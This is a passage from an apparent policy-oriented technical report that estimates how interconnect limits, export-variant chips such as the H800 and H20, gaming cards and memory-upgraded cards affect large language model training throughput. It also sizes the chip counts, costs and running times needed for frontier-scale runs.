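The H800 is not the better chip, but DeepSeek wrote its software for one model on one cluster, whereas Nvidia used a general package that has to handle many models and clusters. Nvidia also used two-way tensor parallelism in the attention layers and recalculated more activations. However, Nvidia's benchmark had an advantage over a real run because it forced the tokens to spread evenly over the experts, so no chip had to wait for an overloaded one. The number of sequences per chip was similar, at 8 for Nvidia and 7.5 for DeepSeek. The comparison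 shows that any penalty from the slower interconnect was small enough for good engineering to outweigh it.

ByteDance's results on H800s support the same conclusion. Jin and colleagues trained a 352-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 240 H800s at an MFU of 32.5 per cent. Nvidia reports 320 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 32.4 per cent of peak, for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on 256 H100s in BF16. The models differ and the two companies may count attention differently, so the match is partly luck, but such similar figures would be hard to reconcile with a large penalty from the slower interconnect.

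Software made much more difference than the choice between these chips. On 1,440 H800s, ByteDance's system processed 1.41 million tokens per second, 1.88 times the 0.75 million achieved with the open-source Megatron-LM package. Software also raised throughput on Frontier, an American supercomputer with AMD chips and slower links than a typical Nvidia cluster. In *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning*, Xu, Shafi and colleagues (2025) kept the most frequent exchanges on the fastest links and compressed the data. For a 20-billion-parameter model, this raised throughput per chip to 1.71 times that of an existing method also designed for slow networks.

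MFU figures from older chips are a poor baseline here. ByteDance's *MegaScale* (2024) reports 55.2 per cent on 12,288 chips, well above anything in this comparison, but those were Ampere chips, the generation before Hopper. The A100, Ampere's flagship, peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, so 55.2 per cent is only 172 trillion. Ampere also had 600 GB/s of NVLink to supply a processor a third as fast as Hopper's. An analyst who expects 55 per cent from an H100 will therefore find a shortfall in every H800 run, even though export rules did not cause it.

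### A range for the penalty

A loss of 0 to 10 per cent relative to an H100 is a defensible estimate for a developer able to design both the model and the software around the chip. The lower end follows from the H100 comparison and from DeepSeek's traffic, in which NVLink was not the bottleneck. The upper end is a judgement. DeepSeek's engineers could presumably have got more out of H100s than Nvidia's general package did, perhaps by using the faster NVLink in ways that the H800 ruled out, but no published run shows how much more.

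A developer that keeps tensor parallelism should expect a loss of 10 to 25 per cent from the slower interconnect. In the example layer, the loss is 27 per cent if no traffic overlaps with arithmetic and 18 per cent if half of it does. These losses shrink in practice because real matrix multiplications run below peak speed, so arithmetic takes longer and traffic takes up a smaller share of the total time. Narrower models lose more, because halving the width halves the traffic but cuts the arithmetic to a quarter. At a width of 4,096 with no overlap, the loss reaches 36 per cent, although a model that small would seldom need eight chips per layer.

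If nothing is known about a programme's software, a reasonable central estimate is that the slower interconnect cuts training throughput by 10 per cent, with a range of 0 to 25 per cent. Ten thousand H800s would then match about 9,000 H100s, with a range of 7,500 to 10,000. That loss is modest for a 56 per cent cut in link speed, and much smaller than the H20's 85 per cent cut in arithmetic speed.

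The discount should apply to the H100's expected MFU on the same kind of model. Applying it to the 34.6 per cent from DeepSeek's run would count the penalty twice, because that run used H800s.

### What a model designer gives up

Throughput does not measure every drawback of a slower interconnect. The four-server limit means that a token cannot always go to the eight experts that suit it best. If those experts were spread randomly across the servers, more than four-fifths of tokens would lose at least one of them. The model adapts to the limit because it is trained under it, and DeepSeek says it checked the routing method's effect on accuracy in smaller models before the full run. Even so, the limit ties the model's design to the layout of one cluster.

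A slower interconnect also limits the designer's choice of model proportions. DualPipe hides traffic only while the ratio of computation to communication holds, so using smaller experts, or more of them per token, could leave chips waiting for data again. DeepSeek calculated that it still could have sent each token to as many as 13 experts with the same communication overhead, because NVLink was underused. A large dense model has no experts to place on separate chips, so it has fewer ways to avoid tensor parallelism and would probably lose more.

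Working around a slower interconnect also takes engineering labour. DeepSeek wrote its own communication routines, partly in Nvidia's low-level instruction language, and hand-tuned how many of each chip's processing units they used. It has since released that software, and Nvidia used it in the H100 test. A programme starting in 2026 therefore needs less engineering work to use these techniques than DeepSeek did in 2024, which is a reason to favour the lower half of the range for recent runs.

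### Why the H20 has a different problem

The H20 has the H100's full NVLink bandwidth but only 15 per cent of its arithmetic throughput, so its links are fast relative to its computing speed. In the example layer, tensor-parallel traffic adds 6 per cent to the H20's time even with no overlap between communication and computation, compared with 94 per cent for the H800.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on the successor to DeepSeek-V3, gives a way to generalise this. In the larger version of the model, every 6.1 trillion FLOP/s of computation needs 1 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth to hide the expert traffic. This figure is the ratio of the 6 × width × d FLOP that an expert of inner size d performs on a token to the 3 × width bytes needed to send the token to the expert and back. Dividing a chip's peak in trillion FLOP/s by 6.1 gives the link speed in GB/s above which more bandwidth brings no benefit.

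| Chip | Link speed needed at BF16 peak | At FP8 peak | NVLink, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 24 GB/s | 49 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| H800 | 162 GB/s | 324 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| H100 | 162 GB/s | 324 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| B300 | 369 GB/s | 738 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

With ordinary 50 GB/s InfiniBand, an H20 could overlap this traffic with computation, even at its full FP8 speed. In practice, no chip reaches its peak, so all of them need less bandwidth than the table shows. The DeepSeek-V3 run reached 432 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, which by this rule needs about 71 GB/s.

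The problem with the H20 is that matching the peak arithmetic of 2,048 H800s takes about 13,700 of them, and each training step has a limited amount of work to divide among the chips. DeepSeek-V3's batch of 15,360 sequences gave each of its 128 pipelines 120 sequences per step. With the same layout, 13,700 H20s would form about 855 pipelines with 18 sequences each. A 16-stage pipeline takes 15 turns to fill, so a conventional schedule would leave the H20s idle for about 45 per cent of the step, compared with 11 per cent for the H800s on the same schedule. A bigger batch would reduce the idle time, but beyond some size the model learns less per token from the extra sequences.

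The H20's NVLink keeps the overhead of tensor parallelism low, so a developer can split each layer across four chips. This cuts the number of pipelines to about 214, gives each one 72 sequences, and lowers the idle share to about 17 per cent.

In ByteDance's tests, MFU fell from 32.5 to 27.9 per cent, a relative loss of 14 per cent, when Jin and colleagues spread a fixed batch over 1,440 H800s instead of 240. They attribute the loss to the shorter queue of work in each pipeline. In a separate test on 32 chips of each type, MFU was higher on slower chips, including the H20, because memory-bound steps take up a smaller share of a slow chip's time. These two effects partly offset each other, so counting an H20 as 15 per cent of an H100 remains a fair starting point for pretraining, though the value may be lower in very large clusters.

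### What 72-chip systems change

Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks connect 72 chips by NVLink at 900 GB/s in each direction, while an H100 or H800 server connects eight. All 64 chips that share a layer's experts therefore fit inside one NVLink network, which removes the need for a four-server limit.

In Nvidia's measurements, sending 4,096 tokens to experts on 64 chips took 4.6 milliseconds on H100s with its best software and under 0.7 milliseconds on GB200s. Unless it is overlapped with computation, this traffic takes 40 to 60 per cent of training time when it crosses between H100 servers, but about 20 per cent inside a 72-chip rack. Nvidia chose not to overlap the two on the GB200, where the main bottleneck became the CPUs, which could not issue instructions to the GPUs fast enough.

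| DeepSeek-V3's design, trained in FP8 | Chips | Tokens per second per chip | Relative to the H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800, DeepSeek's run | 2,048 | 1,542 | 1.0 |
| H100, Nvidia's test | 1,024 | 1,412 | 0.9 |
| GB200, Nvidia's test | 256 | 4,020 | 2.6 |
| GB300, Nvidia's test | 256 | 4,730 | 3.1 |

Most of the gain comes from faster arithmetic. In Nvidia's own tests, the GB200 processed 2.8 times as many tokens as the H100, and its peak BF16 speed is 2.3 to 2.5 times as high. That leaves a further speedup of 13 to 25 per cent from all other differences, including the GB200's larger memory, which allowed Nvidia to recalculate fewer activations. The wider NVLink network can explain only part of that remainder on this model, which DeepSeek designed to work without such a network.

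The benefit of faster links could be greater for models that make use of them, and it is greater for generating text. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a 72-chip system could cut the time for one exchange between experts during generation from 121 to 6.7 microseconds, raising the theoretical limit for a single answer from 67 to about 1,200 tokens per second. They have not tested this, and the calculation assumes that arithmetic takes no longer than communication. If reinforcement learning on long answers takes up a growing share of training, the gap between eight-chip servers and 72-chip racks will matter more than the pretraining figures suggest.

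## Judging gaming cards and memory-upgraded cards

An RTX 4090D and an H20 each count as 15 per cent of an H100 when compared only on BF16 arithmetic speed. The H20's links to other chips are fast enough to sustain that speed in a large cluster. Gaming cards do well in published tests on small clusters, but their slower links slow training more as the model and the cluster grow.

### How gaming cards exchange data

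The below-threshold gaming cards have 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory and no NVLink, so cards in the same server exchange data over PCIe. Nvidia's software also blocks direct transfers between gaming cards, so one card has to copy its data to host memory, the server's main memory, and the other then copies it from there. Network adapters cannot read a gaming card's memory directly either, so data bound for another server also passes through host memory.

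Luo and colleagues, the Tsinghua team that trained Puro-2B, measured these transfers on servers with eight RTX 5090s each. They compared Nvidia's standard drivers with the ones they had altered for their training run. Cards average their gradients using an all-reduce, which gives every card the sum of all the cards' numbers.

| Transfer between RTX 5090s | Standard drivers | Altered drivers |
|---|---|---|
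| One card to another, one direction | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| Delay per transfer | 14.3 microseconds | 0.4 microseconds |
| All-reduce among eight cards in one server | 14.8 GB/s | 27.3 GB/s |
| All-reduce among 24 cards in three servers | 8.9 GB/s | 19.9 GB/s |

Even the H800's reduced NVLink is rated at 200 GB/s in each direction. An estimate for a programme with ordinary cards should use the left-hand column.

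### Two tests inside a single machine

Schultheis and Alistarh measured the speed of LLMQ, their training software for a single workstation, on four RTX 4090s with batches of about 500,000 tokens. To fit a 32-billion-parameter model onto four 24-gigabyte cards, LLMQ keeps data the cards don't immediately need in host memory. It also recalculates activations during the backward pass and stores the master weights and the optimiser's running averages in 16 bits instead of 32. Keeping the weights in host memory adds little traffic, because data passing between the cards has to go through host memory anyway.

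| Model, on four RTX 4090s | FP8 tokens per second | FP8 MFU | BF16 tokens per second | BF16 MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 7,800 | 54% | 5,200 | 67% |
| 32 billion parameters | 3,400 | 51% | 2,200 | 65% |

The FP8 percentages refer to a peak that combines the FP8 and BF16 rates and is nearly twice the BF16 peak. By the 6-FLOP rule, 3,400 tokens per second is 163 trillion FLOP/s per card, or 99 per cent of the RTX 4090's BF16 peak. Multiplying 51 per cent by the BF16 peak would therefore give only about half the true speed. The RTX 4090D's FP8 sums are less precise than a long run is likely to need, so the BF16 result is the safer guide for that card. At 65 per cent MFU, the card would deliver about 96 trillion FLOP/s.

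A large run on four cards is impractical even at high utilisation. At 3,400 tokens per second, training a 32-billion-parameter model on 640 billion tokens, only 20 per parameter, would take six years. The longest run from scratch that Schultheis and Alistarh describe trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens.

The efficiency also depended on custom communication software. When Nvidia's standard communication library replaced it, the 14-billion-parameter model's FP8 speed fell from 7,800 to 4,300 tokens per second. On four L40S professional cards, which allow direct transfers, the same change reduced speed by only about 4 per cent.

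In *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with ROUNDPIPE*, a separate Tsinghua team (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight RTX 4090s in one server. An ordinary pipeline assigns each card a fixed set of layers, so the others wait for the card with the most work. RoundPipe keeps the whole model in host memory and sends the next few layers to each card in turn. Each card runs several portions of the batch through its layers while it loads its next set. Meanwhile, the server's CPU updates the weights, so each step uses weights that are one update old.

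For models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, RoundPipe was 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best existing software on the same cards. Its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of cards, from one to eight. Earlier work found that communication took up about 70 per cent of training time with DeepSpeed, a widely used package, on servers like these.

The eight RTX 4090s also reached at least 76 per cent of the speed that existing software achieved on eight A800s. The A800 is an export variant of the A100 with slower NVLink, and its BF16 peak is nearly twice the RTX 4090's. This comparison favours the gaming cards, because RoundPipe also made the A800s up to 1.47 times as fast.

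RoundPipe needs about 20 bytes of host memory per parameter, or 652 gigabytes for the 32-billion-parameter model. Luo, Gao and colleagues also ran a 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on the server, but only with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The speeds they report are averages over ten training steps on one server. They outline how RoundPipe could work across several servers but give no measurements.

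### A complete run on 24 and then 96 cards

Puro-2B is the best evidence that gaming cards can handle a complete training run, because it was trained from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens across more than one server. Luo and colleagues trained it on 24 RTX 5090s for 10.4 days and then on 96 for another 7.2. They used only data and pipeline parallelism, and avoided tensor parallelism because it sends data between cards too often. Throughput per card fell from 238 to 192 trillion FLOP/s when they moved to the larger cluster, or from 73 to 59 per cent of the effective peak for the run's mix of FP8 and BF16.

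The batch stayed at 1,536 sequences, about 6.3 million tokens, so each of the 96 cards did a quarter as much arithmetic between gradient exchanges as each card did in the 24-card run. The token counts and running times imply that a step took 12.9 seconds on 24 cards and 4.1 seconds on 96, compared with the 3.2 seconds that perfect scaling would have given.

Those two step times give a rough forecast for larger clusters. If part of each step shrinks proportionally as cards are added and the rest stays fixed, the fixed part is about 1.1 seconds. With 384 cards and the same batch, a step would take 1.8 seconds, and each card would deliver about 105 trillion FLOP/s, less than half its rate in the 24-card cluster. The forecast is crude because the team also changed the pipeline layout between the two phases. A larger batch would reduce this drop in per-card speed.

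Standard drivers would have slowed the run because they cut the all-reduce rate among 24 cards by a factor of 2.25. If all 1.1 seconds of fixed time were communication and grew by the same factor, throughput would fall by 10 per cent to about 215 trillion FLOP/s on 24 cards, and by 25 per cent to about 143 trillion on 96. Some of the fixed time probably has other causes, so the actual losses would probably be smaller.

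By the 6-FLOP rule, training Puro-2B took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 300 times as many parameters, took almost 200 times as much compute.

### Why a trillion-parameter model is harder

At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a trillion-parameter model takes 16 terabytes. That would fill 667 cards of 24 gigabytes or 500 cards of 32 gigabytes, with no room for activations. RoundPipe's method would need about 20 terabytes of host memory, the combined memory of 25 servers like the one in the test.

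Memory capacity alone would not stop a large programme. Such a programme would need about 13,800 RTX 4090Ds to match the peak arithmetic of the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3, and 16 terabytes spread over that many cards is little more than one gigabyte each. But a card can calculate only with weights in its own memory, so the cards have to move more data as the programme spreads the model more thinly.

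A training step for a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would take 11 seconds of calculation on 13,800 cards. This assumes a batch of 63 million tokens, the size DeepSeek-V3 used, and that the cards share the arithmetic equally and each sustain the 96 trillion FLOP/s of the LLMQ test. Communication would take much longer if the cards also shard everything, as gaming cards usually must when a model exceeds their memory. Each card would have to gather 2 terabytes of BF16 weights in the forward pass, gather them again in the backward pass, and send out 2 terabytes of gradients. Moving those 6 terabytes would take 11 minutes at the 8.9 GB/s that 24 cards reached with standard drivers.

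Tensor parallelism would avoid gathering the weights, but its messages are also too large for PCIe. In the earlier eight-chip example layer, each chip sends about 940 megabytes over the two passes, which takes an H20 2.1 milliseconds over NVLink. Sending the same data over PCIe at 14.8 GB/s takes 64 milliseconds, while an RTX 4090D needs about 34 milliseconds for the arithmetic. The links would therefore be the bottleneck even if the card did all its arithmetic while sending data.

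The remaining option is to combine pipeline and expert parallelism, as DeepSeek did. By the rule in *DeepSeek-V4*, an RTX 4090D running at its BF16 peak needs 24 GB/s to hide expert traffic behind computation, the same as an H20. The Puro-2B cluster had one 400-gigabit network adapter per eight-card server, which gives each card 6.25 GB/s in each direction, an eighth of what H800s and H20s typically have. At that speed, an RTX 4090D could sustain at most 38 trillion FLOP/s, or 26 per cent of its peak.

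DeepSeek's method of sending each token only once to each server could at best double that limit to 52 per cent, but the cards would then have to forward the tokens over PCIe. More network adapters would also help. An RTX 4090D's PCIe link can carry 32 GB/s in each direction, so a much better network could in principle supply the 24 GB/s. But programmes choose these cards partly because they are cheap, and such a network would add considerably to the total cost. The data would also still have to pass through host memory.

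Using this many cards would also leave the cluster idle for roughly 45 per cent of each step, as in the H20 example. H20s can reduce this idle time by using NVLink, which gaming cards lack.

If expert traffic limits the cards to 26 to 52 per cent of their peak and the pipeline leaves them idle for 45 per cent of the step, they reach 14 to 29 per cent of peak. Gradient exchanges, recalculated activations and uneven loads reduce this further. A reasonable working range for a frontier-size run on ordinary gaming cards is 10 to 25 per cent MFU, but this is a judgement because nobody has published such a run. DeepSeek-V3's MFU on H800s was 34.6 per cent. On these assumptions, an RTX 4090D is worth about 4 to 11 per cent of an H100, rather than 15 per cent.

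For training a model of up to about 30 billion parameters on a few dozen cards, the same card is worth at least the full 15 per cent of an H100. If it sustains 96 trillion FLOP/s and an H100 runs the same job at 40 per cent MFU, the card is worth 24 per cent. A programme that uses its gaming cards for small experiments can therefore free its H800s and H20s for the main run, and an estimate of usable compute should count the gaming cards at the higher rate for that work.

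### What a memory upgrade changes

A memory-upgraded card uses the original card's processor. A workshop moves the processor to a new circuit board with room for memory chips on both sides, and usually fits a cooler designed for crowded servers. The best-documented examples are the 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 and RTX 4090D and the 32-gigabyte RTX 4080 Super, each with twice its original memory.

For *Testing the 4090 48GB*, the blogger main-horse remotely tested a server with seven memory-upgraded RTX 4090s. The upgraded card multiplied matrices at 170 trillion FLOP/s, 3 per cent above the rated BF16 speed of an ordinary RTX 4090. While generating text, it read its memory at 916 to 931 GB/s, against a rated peak of about 1,010. Data copied to the added memory and back was correct. An all-reduce among the seven cards ran at 17 GB/s, close to the rate of ordinary gaming cards with standard drivers.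 main-horse later added that a known workaround for enabling direct transfers between cards does not work on the upgraded version, so a cluster of them may not match Puro-2B's faster exchanges.

The extra memory reduces the number of cards needed to hold one copy of a model. The table's counts are calculated at 16 bytes per parameter, excluding memory for activations. The 96-gigabyte RTX 5090 is listed as its sellers advertise it, assuming it is as fast as the ordinary card.

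| Card | Memory | Memory bandwidth | BF16, trillion FLOP/s | Cards to hold 32 billion parameters | Cards to hold 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090D | 24 GB | 1.01 TB/s | 147 | 22 | 667 |
| RTX 4090D, upgraded | 48 GB | 1.01 TB/s | 147 | 11 | 334 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1.79 TB/s | 210 | 16 | 500 |
| RTX 5090, upgraded (as advertised) | 96 GB | 1.79 TB/s | 210 | 6 | 167 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 148 | 6 | 167 |

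### How much the extra memory speeds up training

Extra memory can make a card up to a third faster by letting it store activations instead of recalculating them. The gain is smaller if the added memory holds only some of the activations.

Extra memory also allows larger batches. A card that loads weights from host memory spends the same time on each load whether it then processes two sequences or ten, so a larger batch spreads that time over more tokens. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, measured this on two older Nvidia cards, using software that passes a model through a single GPU layer by layer. One was an RTX 3090 with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the other was an RTX A6000, a professional card of the same generation, with 48 gigabytes.

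| Model | Largest batch, 24 GB | Largest batch, 48 GB | Trillion FLOP/s, 24 GB | Trillion FLOP/s, 48 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 5 | 12 | 35.1 | 55.7 |
| 14 billion parameters | 3 | 9 | 30.2 | 56.8 |

The 48-gigabyte A6000 was 1.6 times as fast as the RTX 3090 on the smaller model and 1.9 times as fast on the larger one. Memory cannot account for the whole difference, because the A6000 also has a 9 per cent higher peak computing speed and, in this test, had a PCIe connection twice as fast. A memory-upgraded RTX 4090 keeps the original card's PCIe speed, so it should gain less.

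The speed gain from a larger batch disappears once the batch is large enough to hide the transfers. When Luo, Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on an ordinary 24-gigabyte RTX 4090, RoundPipe's speed stopped rising at about three sequences per portion of the batch. A programme with software that good would gain little speed from a larger batch. The case for more memory was stronger in 2023. In *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) benchmarked servers with eight A800s, RTX 4090s or RTX 3090s and found that moving data to host memory slowed training considerably.

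The LLMQ tests also compared the RTX 4090 with the L40S, a card of the same generation with twice as much memory, 48 gigabytes. Four L40S cards processed 24 to 37 per cent more tokens per second than four RTX 4090s on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. The comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because the L40S also has a higher rated arithmetic speed, although heat or power limits kept it from sustaining that speed. But the result suggests that, with good software, doubling a gaming card's memory would not come close to doubling its training speed.

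For a programme with good software, it is defensible to assume that a memory-upgraded card performs 0 to 30 per cent better than the ordinary card. Any gain should be counted in the MFU, and the H100-equivalent count by peak arithmetic should stay the same. Poor software would justify a higher figure, mainly because the ordinary card would perform so badly.

In a very large run, halving the number of cards per model copy helps little. If a programme used 48-gigabyte cards to cut its pipeline from 16 stages to eight, the 13,800 cards would form twice as many pipelines, and each would get half as many sequences per step. Each pipeline would fill in seven turns instead of 15 but process about nine sequences instead of 18, so the idle share would fall only from about 45 to 44 per cent. A shorter pipeline would also make fewer transfers between stages, but those were already light. The links would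 limit expert traffic as much as before.

Generation benefits more clearly from the added memory. On the upgraded RTX 4090, main-horse ran a 13-billion-parameter model at 36 tokens per second, generating one answer at a time. The model took 26.7 gigabytes in BF16, more than an ordinary 4090 can hold. In reinforcement learning, a 48-gigabyte card can therefore generate answers from models that would otherwise have to be compressed or split between two cards, and it can hold more answers at once. An H20 is still much better for this work because it has twice the upgraded card's memory and four times its memory bandwidth.

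### Prices and the doubtful 96-gigabyte cards

Reported prices for 48-gigabyte cards vary widely. TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs* gives about $2,500 for an upgraded RTX 4090D in China, compared with $7,000 for the RTX 6000 Ada, an official 48-gigabyte professional card. In April 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* gave a range of 20,000 to 40,000 yuan, or $2,735 to $5,470. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* describes an upgraded RTX 4090 that a Russian shop listed at $4,400.

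Most of the cost of a memory-upgraded RTX 4090 is the original card. According to Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules*, the new parts cost about $430, and finished cards sell for around $3,320 in China. Even at its launch price of $1,599, the original card costs nearly four times as much as the new parts.

TweakTown also reports that Chinese cloud companies rent out upgraded RTX 4080 Supers for as little as $0.03 an hour. That is too low to be a normal commercial rate, since a card rented every hour of the year would earn only about $263. The price may be a promotion or an error, and it is a poor basis for a cost estimate.

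Reports of upgraded RTX 5090s should be treated with more caution. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* reports that a Shenzhen manufacturer listed a 96-gigabyte version for $3,888 in September 2026, 35 per cent less than an ordinary 32-gigabyte card cost in the United States. Tom's Hardware considered the card technically plausible because Nvidia sells a professional card of the same generation with 96 gigabytes. Gerke, in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*, questioned both the price and the specifications.

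Another 96-gigabyte card appeared in November on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, sold only to business customers as part of a complete PC. HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) lists 16 Samsung memory modules of 3 gigabytes each, which total 48 gigabytes, so the card would need another 16 to reach 96. VIK-on, a Russian technician, said that the card uses the design of the RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q, a professional card that Nvidia sells with 96 gigabytes. HardverFokusz.hu puts the price of such workstation cards at 16,500 euros or more. A genuine 96-gigabyte card at $3,888 would cost far less than that, so an analyst should list these cards as unconfirmed until someone tests one.

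### How many cards workshops have rebuilt

The evidence of how many cards are modified concerns gaming cards rebuilt for servers, which may or may not have extra memory. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* describes one factory's output in December 2023, after that October's export rule. The factory's managers told the *Financial Times* that their main customers were public enterprises and small AI laboratories that had not stockpiled data-centre chips. 4,000 RTX 4090s have about the same peak BF16 throughput as 670 H100s. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* reports on a later video of a factory rebuilding the newer RTX 5090s to fit in servers.

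Upgrading a gaming card's memory adds no processors to a country's stock. Workshops make each 48-gigabyte RTX 4090D from a 24-gigabyte one, so an analyst who starts from imports or sales of gaming cards would count the same processors twice by adding the workshops' output.

The supply of donor cards limits how many more cards can be upgraded. Tom's Hardware noted that RTX 4090s were already becoming scarce when it described the $142 kit. Chinese data centres with too little work are another source. In April 2025, they were selling RTX 4090Ds, and less than 20 per cent of the country's AI data-centre capacity was reportedly in use. These sales move existing cards to new owners, so they can increase one programme's compute without changing the national total.

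Scarcity also leads to fraud. *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* (Nasir, 2026) describes a card whose processor was a piece of plastic. Purchase records for second-hand cards are therefore weaker evidence than tests of working cards, particularly when the price is far below the market rate.

### Warranties, errors and failures

A buyer of an upgraded card should assume that Nvidia will not repair or replace it. Liu (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly denies RTX 5090 warranty over faded serial number*, reports that Nvidia rejected claims even from owners of unaltered cards whose serial numbers were unreadable. Any warranty on an upgraded card has to come from the workshop that upgraded it or the shop that sold it.

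A buyer also cannot assume that error correction works on a workshop's board. Memory chips occasionally flip a bit, and error-correcting memory detects and repairs most such faults. Without it, a wrong value can enter a gradient and reach every copy of the model at the next exchange. Nvidia's own 96-gigabyte professional card includes error correction, according to heise online's *RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell*. A short test like main-horse's would probably miss a fault that appears once a week.

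Nobody has published dependable failure rates for upgraded cards. The card from the Russian shop held a steady clock speed through half an hour of heavy load, with the processor at 70°C and the memory at 86°C. Its fan reached 65 decibels and more than 5,000 rpm. The result is reassuring about the cooler, but the test was too short to show whether the card would survive a training run lasting weeks.

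Larger clusters lose more time to failures, because one failed card usually stops the whole run until the programme replaces it and restarts from the last saved copy. If 5 per cent of cards failed each year and each failure stopped the cluster for half an hour, a cluster of 2,048 H800s would lose about 0.6 per cent of its time, and one of 13,800 RTX 4090Ds would lose about 4 per cent. If 15 per cent of the gaming cards failed each year, the loss would be about 12 per cent. These failure rates are assumptions, but they are a reason to allow for downtime in a large gaming-card cluster, and to allow for more if workshops rebuilt the cards.

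## Adding up chips, money and power for a whole run

Downtime is the last correction that an estimate of training compute needs. With it, the whole calculation fits on one line:

usable training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × MFU × seconds × share of time running

The last term is the share of calendar time that the cluster spends training rather than restarting or waiting for repairs. If a developer averaged its MFU over all calendar time, the figure already accounts for downtime, so this term should be 1.

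*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula to size a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but with a mismatched peak and MFU. It multiplies an H100 peak of 2,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is the FP8 rate, by an MFU of 55.2 per cent. The result is 1,104 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip, whereas DeepSeek-V3's run achieved 342 trillion. A 90-day run would need about 350 chips at the paper's rate and about 1,130 at DeepSeek's.

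### Defining the H100-equivalent

Dividing one chip's entries in the formula by the H100's gives its value in H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = chips × (peak × MFU × share of time running) ÷ (the same three figures for an H100)

Many published counts use only a chip's peak rate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* divides a chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. The two methods agree on the H20, at 0.15, as long as its MFU matches the H100's. They disagree on the RTX 4090D, which counts as 0.15 or 0.30 on paper, depending on the accumulation precision, but only about 0.04 to 0.11 in a frontier-size run. Nvidia's Rubin counts as 8.8 by its 8-bit rate and 4.0 by its BF16 rate. An H100-equivalent total is therefore hard to interpret unless its source gives the number format and states whether the count allows for efficiency.

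### Two worked runs

Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule. A programme would need about 13,700 H20s in place of the 2,048 H800s to finish it in the same 54 days at equal MFU. That is less than 1 per cent of the 1.46 million H20s in IFP's count. The chips would cost about $157 million at the 2025 price of $11,500 each. With only 2,048 H20s, the run would take 361 days.

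The second example is a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times as large as the first. Frontier developers work near this size. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

One H100 running nonstop for 100 days at 40 per cent MFU does 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and one H20 does 5.1 × 10²⁰. The run therefore takes about 29,000 H100s or 195,500 H20s. The table shows how the count changes with MFU and running time.

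| MFU | Chip | 60 days | 100 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | H100 | 48,800 | 29,300 | 16,300 |
| 40% | H20 | 325,800 | 195,500 | 108,600 |
| 30% | H100 | 65,000 | 39,000 | 21,700 |
| 30% | H20 | 434,500 | 260,700 | 144,800 |
| 20% | H100 | 97,500 | 58,500 | 32,500 |
| 20% | H20 | 651,700 | 391,000 | 217,200 |

The H20 count varies by a factor of six across the table, nearly as much as the difference between the two chips. Forty per cent is optimistic because it is above Epoch AI's range for pretraining.

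Doing the run in 100 days on RTX 4090Ds would take 315,000 to 787,000 cards at the 10 to 25 per cent MFU estimated for clusters of gaming cards. At 40 per cent MFU, 197,000 would be enough, but no known cluster of gaming cards comes close to that efficiency at such a size, because the links between the cards are too slow.

The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. A 100-day run of that size at 40 per cent MFU would take 146,000 H100s or 978,000 H20s, two-thirds of the H20s in IFP's count. Companies may have done larger runs that outsiders don't know about. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 and that almost none of the past year's leading models have even a rough estimate. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir_Nesov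 guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If so, a 100-day run would need 2.9 million H20s, twice as many as IFP thinks Nvidia made.

### Buying time instead of chips

Extending a run is the simplest way to make up for slow chips. Malagon and colleagues treat training time as a policy option for countries with few accelerators, since going from 90 to 150 days cuts the number of chips needed by 40 per cent. Frontier developers have also lengthened their runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects that source of growth may end after 2027.

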